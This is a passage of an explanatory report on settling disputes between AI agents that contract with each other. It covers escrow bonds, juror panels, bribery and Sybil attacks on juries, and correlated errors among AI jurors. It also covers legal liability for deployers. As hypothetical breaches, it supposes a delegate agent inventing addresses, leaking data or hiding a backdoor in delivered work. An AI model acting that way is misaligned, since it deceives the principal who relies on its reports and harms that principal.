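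Agarwal and colleagues instead used software that kept changing the rewards of a programming model and its auditor while both were training. This reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. A cannot use this method when B is a stranger's agent, because A does not control B's training.

### A dispute from escrow to ruling

Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure that assumes the work is good unless the principal objects. For the record-cleaning job, it could work as follows:

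1. A pays the $100 fee and B pays the $200 bond into escrow, an account that neither of them controls.
2. B delivers the file, and a dispute period of perhaps 72 hours begins.
3. If A does not object in time, the escrow account pays B $300.
4. If A objects, it names the term that B broke and posts a matching bond of $200.
5. Software settles any question it can, such as whether a row number is missing.
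6. A panel of human experts or AI agents decides the rest.
7. If the panel finds a breach, A recovers its fee and its bond, and B loses its bond. Otherwise B receives the fee and recovers its bond, and A loses its own.

The matching bond discourages frivolous objections, but it also deters principals with reasonable suspicions. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate how sure a challenger must be before a challenge pays. If it risks r dollars for each dollar it could win, and its inspection costs a fraction c of the possible winnings, the minimum is

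(r + c) ÷ (1 + r).

With two $200 bonds and a $5 inspection, a challenger must be 51% sure of winning for a challenge to be worth making. If it had to post only $100, it would need to be only 35% sure, but groundless challenges would also be cheaper. A can easily use a sample to prove that addresses were invented, so the bond should not deter it from reporting them. The bond is more likely to deter A from complaining about a leak that it only suspects B of causing.

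Some breaches also come to light only after the dispute period. Customers may not report fake invoices for a month, and a backdoor may stay hidden for a year. Under Tomašev and colleagues' procedure, an error that A discovers this late affects only B's reputation. A could instead ask for the bond to stay locked for three months, which would cost B about $2.50 in lost interest at 5% a year.

A panel also costs money. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) works through a $2,000 dispute between a client and a software developer. The system draws three jurors at random, and the party that files the dispute pays $5 for each. Each juror first submits a scrambled vote and reveals it later, so that jurors cannot copy one another. Two of the three side with the client, who gets the money back after about four days. Those two earn $7 each plus a share of the fine paid by the third, who earns nothing. The ruling costs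 $15, which is reasonable for a $2,000 dispute but would take 15% of B's fee.

The loser may appeal to a panel of 7 jurors, then 15, then 31. At $5 per juror, the first appeal requires $75 in advance and the last requires $315, of which nearly half is a refundable bond. For a $100 job, the loser would usually not appeal the first ruling.

### Panels that reward agreement

Kleros and Schuh's system pay jurors who vote for the winning side and fine those who don't. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate often pick the same answer because each expects the others to pick it. If the truth is the most obvious answer, jurors should agree on it.

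However, these rules reward jurors for predicting the ruling rather than for being right. A juror who finds the evidence against B convincing, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the others will clear B, expects to earn more by voting to clear it. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors agree on the truth was only a conjecture. Schuh reports that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, but that number doesn't show how many rulings were correct.

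Both systems weight the draw by stake, so a Sybil owner needs more stake, not more identities, to win more seats. The table shows how often an owner with a given share of the stake would control a majority if each draw is independent.

| Owner's share of the stake | Majority of 3 jurors | Majority of 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 87% |

Appeals therefore protect B against an owner with a minority of the stake but help an owner with a majority. Schuh's system also allows each juror only one seat per panel, which gives a wealthy owner a reason to split its stake among several names. A court can make the extra names harder to obtain by requiring every juror to hold a credential.

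Bribing jurors may be cheaper for an attacker. Schuh prices each bribe at the juror's fee plus the fine for losing. In the $2,000 example, if the jurors' stakes are in dollars, bribing two of the three jurors would cost $410. Winning all four rounds would take 30 votes and cost $6,150, so the protection against bribery depends on the victim appealing every time. The real price could be lower, because the attacker can promise to pay jurors only if the side it asks them to vote for loses. If enough jurors accept, that side wins and the attacker pays nothing.

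Votes weighted by money are vulnerable too. UMA, a service that settles disputed facts, let token holders vote directly instead of drawing a jury. According to Schuh, one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on the site Polymarket in March 2025.

AI jurors might be cheap enough for a $100 dispute, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The votes of n jurors contain about as much independent information as those of

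n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

independent jurors. For these three models, the result is 1.4. If the correlation stayed the same, an appeal to 31 AI jurors would raise it only to 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar problem in nine models from seven families. When all nine agreed on how two sentences were related, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent jurors of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators were noticeably more independent on the same measure. Neither experiment involved contract disputes, where the correlation may differ, and people disagree on many of the questions Kohli used.

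Paying jurors for voting with the majority makes shared bias more harmful. If two of three AI jurors make the same mistake, both get paid, and the third pays a fine for being right. A market could instead mix in old disputes with known answers and pay jurors for getting those right. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors before choosing a voting rule.

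### False accusations by the principal

A might receive a good file and claim that B broke the contract, so that it can recover its fee and keep the work. Whether this pays depends on how often the panel makes mistakes and on who receives the loser's bond. If the bond goes to the winner, a successful lie earns A $300 (its $100 fee plus B's $200 bond) and a failed one costs it $200, so lying pays if the panel wrongly sides with A more than 40% of the time. If lost bonds go to a market fund, a successful lie earns A only its $100 fee, so lying pays only if the panel wrongly sides with A more than 67% of the time.

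Sending B's bond to the market fund therefore discourages false accusations, but it also gives A less reason to look for real breaches. If A received B's bond as well as its fee, a $5 check would be worthwhile once the breach rate reached 1.7%, instead of 5%. A reasonable compromise is to pay A for its proven loss and the cost of checking, and send the rest to the fund.

A could also tamper with the evidence, for example by damaging the file after delivery. To prevent this, B can place a digital fingerprint of the file in escrow when it delivers. A should do the same with its list of known correct addresses before the work starts, so that A cannot change it later.

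An honest B may still give in to a threat. If B thinks the panel has a 5% chance of wrongly taking its $300, a dispute would cost it $15 on average, so it would do better to accept $90 for the job than to insist on the full $100 and risk a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Kleros makes the loser pay the winner's arbitration fees. That reduces the cost of defending against a false claim, but the risk of a wrong ruling remains.

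In the paper's simulations, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when claimants exaggerated the damage and nobody challenged the claims. A delegate therefore has to watch for claims against it even after finishing the work, and an honest delegate that is offline during the challenge period could lose money by default.

### Whose contract it is and who pays

If the bond is too small, A has to look for someone else to pay, because B owns nothing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent and that the worst consequence it faces for breaking a contract is being shut down.

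The agreement to clean the records is probably a contract between the retailer and B's owner, even if no person at either firm read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat an agent as an instrument of whoever deployed it, and hold the deployer to what the agent agreed to. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that electronic agents form. If B delivers invented addresses, the retailer would claim against the owner for breach of contract.

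The law is less clear when an agent does something that its owner neither ordered nor expected. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that the owner may deny responsibility for such conduct. It adds that liability for harm outside a contract can depend on how much control the owner had over the agent, so an owner might escape liability by failing to supervise it.

Legal scholars have debated for decades whether AI systems could be legal persons or make contracts, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites work on the question from as early as 1992. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a more recent proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt to divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent. Each party's share would reflect its ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. This would make it harder for an owner to benefit from poor supervision, but a court would have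 to decide what each party could have prevented.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the European Union's new directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. It makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects that arise when a system continues to learn after its release. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court can presume the product was defective. The directive compensates individuals rather than companies, so it would not cover the retailer's losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, announcing the decision in February 2025.

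It is unclear whether B's owner would be bound if a software error led B to accept a job at an absurd price, since the owner could argue that it never authorised the deal. It is also unclear whether a court would respect a ruling by anonymous jurors or let the loser bring the same claim again.

A legal claim is little use if A cannot find anyone to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls an agent an "orphan" if its deployer has died, dissolved, become anonymous or never existed as a legal person. Ruan and Zhang's market reduces this risk by tying every agent to a human owner who bears its penalties. However, an owner can still die or disappear after registering. If B becomes an orphan, the bond in escrow may be the only money the retailer can recover.
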